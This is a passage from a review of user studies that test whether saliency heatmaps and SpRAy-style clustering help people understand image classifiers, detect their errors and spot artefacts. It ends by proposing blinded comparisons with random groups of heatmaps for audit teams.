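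These medians are a coarse measure. In the control group, people who were given a warning rated the flawed classifier above the sound one, which is hard to explain except as chance. A recommendation also combines two judgements that an auditor makes separately, whether the classifier relies on an artefact and whether it is good enough to use. Someone might notice the artefact and still recommend the classifier.

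### Predicting a classifier's answers

Other researchers have tested understanding more directly by asking people to predict a classifier's answers. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues recruited 1,150 people for three such tasks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images shown without heatmaps. After screening, the researchers analysed data from about 240 people per task, or roughly 30 for each kind of heatmap or comparison condition.

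The first task used a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the last round, people who had studied Grad-CAM heatmaps predicted its answers correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for people who had seen no heatmaps. SmoothGrad and a method that covers parts of the image also helped significantly. The benefit was smaller in the second task, which used two families of leaves that untrained people find hard to tell apart. There, people predicted correctly 86.3% of the time with SmoothGrad and 78.6% without heatmaps.

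The third task used kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, with a classifier that often confused them. None of the six heatmap methods helped significantly. Colin and colleagues suggest this is because heatmaps show only where to look, which is enough when the classifier relies on snow but not when it relies on the ears of two similar foxes. Across the three tasks, heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions looked alike in both classes. Scores on a standard erasure test of faithfulness did not predict which heatmaps would help.

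This is encouraging for auditors looking for artefacts such as copyright tags, which look nothing like the object, but less so for those trying to distinguish a legitimate feature from an illegitimate one in the same place.

Heatmaps helped much less in the experiment closest to SpRAy's original setting. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, used LRP heatmaps from a network trained on PASCAL VOC. They asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether the network would detect a horse or a cat in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants saw 12 examples that the network represented similarly, including some it had got wrong. Half the participants also saw the examples' heatmaps.

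People with heatmaps were right 60.7% of the time, and people without them 55.1%. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra correct answer per 14 questions. Participants also overestimated the network, expecting it to be right in 67.3% of cases when it was right in 42.9%.

The heatmaps had a larger effect on what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network used. Of the features named by people with heatmaps, 83.9% were ones a heatmap could pick out, such as parts of the animal, compared with 54.6% for people without heatmaps, who more often mentioned the background and colour. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that heatmaps may distract people from general properties such as contrast. But nobody had established which features this network used, so people with heatmaps may have been right to mention the background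 less often.

### Noticing mistakes

Heatmaps can also make a wrong answer look convincing. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 50 participants each. In one, participants saw a photograph of a bird and a Grad-CAM heatmap for a classifier's prediction, without species names, and judged whether the prediction was right. They accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones.

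In another study, participants saw heatmaps for four possible species and tried to pick the correct species. They succeeded 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right but 26.4% when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When asked instead which species the classifier had chosen, they did better on its wrong predictions, answering correctly 53.6% of the time.

These percentages do not measure SpRAy's error rate, because an auditor usually knows the correct labels and wants to know why the classifier chose them. The tendency to accept a plausible heatmap is still a concern, since a main group of heatmaps with relevance on horses could easily reassure someone who wants the classifier to be sound.

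*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review, separates tasks about the image, such as finding a tumour, from tasks about the AI, such as reporting its biases. Results from one kind of task may not apply to the other, and the evidence about doctors comes mostly from tasks about the image. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of medical studies, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

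*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, November 2026) tested whether a program could use heatmaps to detect errors. The study covered 303,768 decisions by each of two chest X-ray classifiers, at the hospital that supplied the training images and at two others. For each heatmap, the program measured how strongly relevance was concentrated in the appropriate part of the chest. Adding this measure to the classifier's own confidence never improved error detection by more than 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For one classifier, the link between well-placed relevance and correct answers reversed between hospitals. A person might notice something other than location, such as a tag, but the result suggests that relevance in the right place is not a reliable sign of a correct answer.

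Recent studies with human participants often measure something easier than finding a fault. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students whether heatmaps gave enough information and made them trust the classification. Such ratings are weak evidence, because people in the bird experiments also found explanations of wrong answers convincing. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) asked 200 people to use a heatmap to tell which of two objects in a picture the model was focusing on. This tests whether people can read a heatmap, but only when they are given the two possible answers.

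### From single heatmaps to groups

A search of preprints found no study that tested people on SpRAy's clusters. A cluster could well be easier to interpret than a single heatmap, because a reader who sees the same bright corner in twenty heatmaps has reason to look for a tag there.

Showing people more heatmaps may not be enough. In the husky task, people with Grad-CAM heatmaps were about 22 percentage points ahead of those without after five examples and 21 points ahead after fifteen. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which introduced TCAV, 50 people saw four images at a time with their heatmaps and judged which of two concepts mattered more to the model. They were right 52% of the time, where chance was 50%, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. However, SpRAy's main addition is grouping similar heatmaps, which neither experiment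 did.

The best evidence about groups of images comes from work that used photographs without heatmaps. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, studied two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, that group pictures on which a model makes many errors. They showed groups of 20 pictures to 15 computer science students and asked them to describe where the model failed, for example "broccoli on pizza". The researchers then gathered new pictures that fitted each description and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on those pictures was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy for the class.

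By this standard, 73% of the descriptions based on Domino's groups were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot's and 35% for random collections of errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random collections was statistically significant. Good grouping can therefore help people reach the right conclusion.

But how well a description fitted its group barely predicted whether it was correct. Among descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions based on the two algorithms' groups. Three people described each group. Their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the algorithms' groups and all different for 30%.

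The students also found patterns in the random collections, where their descriptions fitted an average of 8.8 pictures out of 20. This is unsurprising because photographs have many features that can coincide. Suppose a class has 50 incidental features, such as a fence or a cloudy sky, each appearing independently in a fifth of its pictures. In a random group of ten, there is about a 27% chance that at least six pictures share the same feature. An auditor who looked at 20 such groups would expect to find a "shared feature" in five or six.

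SpRAy's heatmaps might protect against this error by ruling out a fence that receives no relevance. They might also make it worse, because a cluster produced by an algorithm looks like a discovery even if the settings created it. An experiment to find out which effect is stronger would need a comparison group that saw the same pictures without heatmaps. People can do fairly well without them. In *Two4Two* (2021), 30 people used a simple method based on example images to study a classifier of artificial animals, and 43% noticed a planted colour bias and 47% a planted rotation bias. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) found that people could not identify the relevant features from concepts that an algorithm had discovered.

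### When the investigators are the readers

So far, the people judging SpRAy's clusters have mostly been researchers with an interest in the result. For example, Anders and colleagues themselves judged which ImageNet classes contained artefacts. Prior knowledge can also influence what counts as a success. In the Atari games, SpRAy separated phases of play that Lapuschkin and colleagues had already observed by hand.

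Knowing the expected answer can affect the analysis before anyone names a cluster, as it may have when Delzer and Bender drew their groups by hand. An investigator who tries several layers and plots, then stops when a familiar artefact appears, may credit the clustering with finding something the investigator already knew.

Independent readers would help check whether heatmaps share a visible feature. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) asked crowd workers whether the highlighted feature looked the same across panels of heatmaps, and accepted a set only if at least four workers agreed. Agreement among workers does not show that the model depends on the feature.

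An audit team could adapt this method by mixing SpRAy's clusters with random groups of heatmaps from the same class. Without knowing which groups were random, readers would name a feature that each group shared or say that they saw none. If they named features nearly as often for the random groups, the team should put little trust in their names for the real clusters. The team could then use the images to test features that several readers had named independently.
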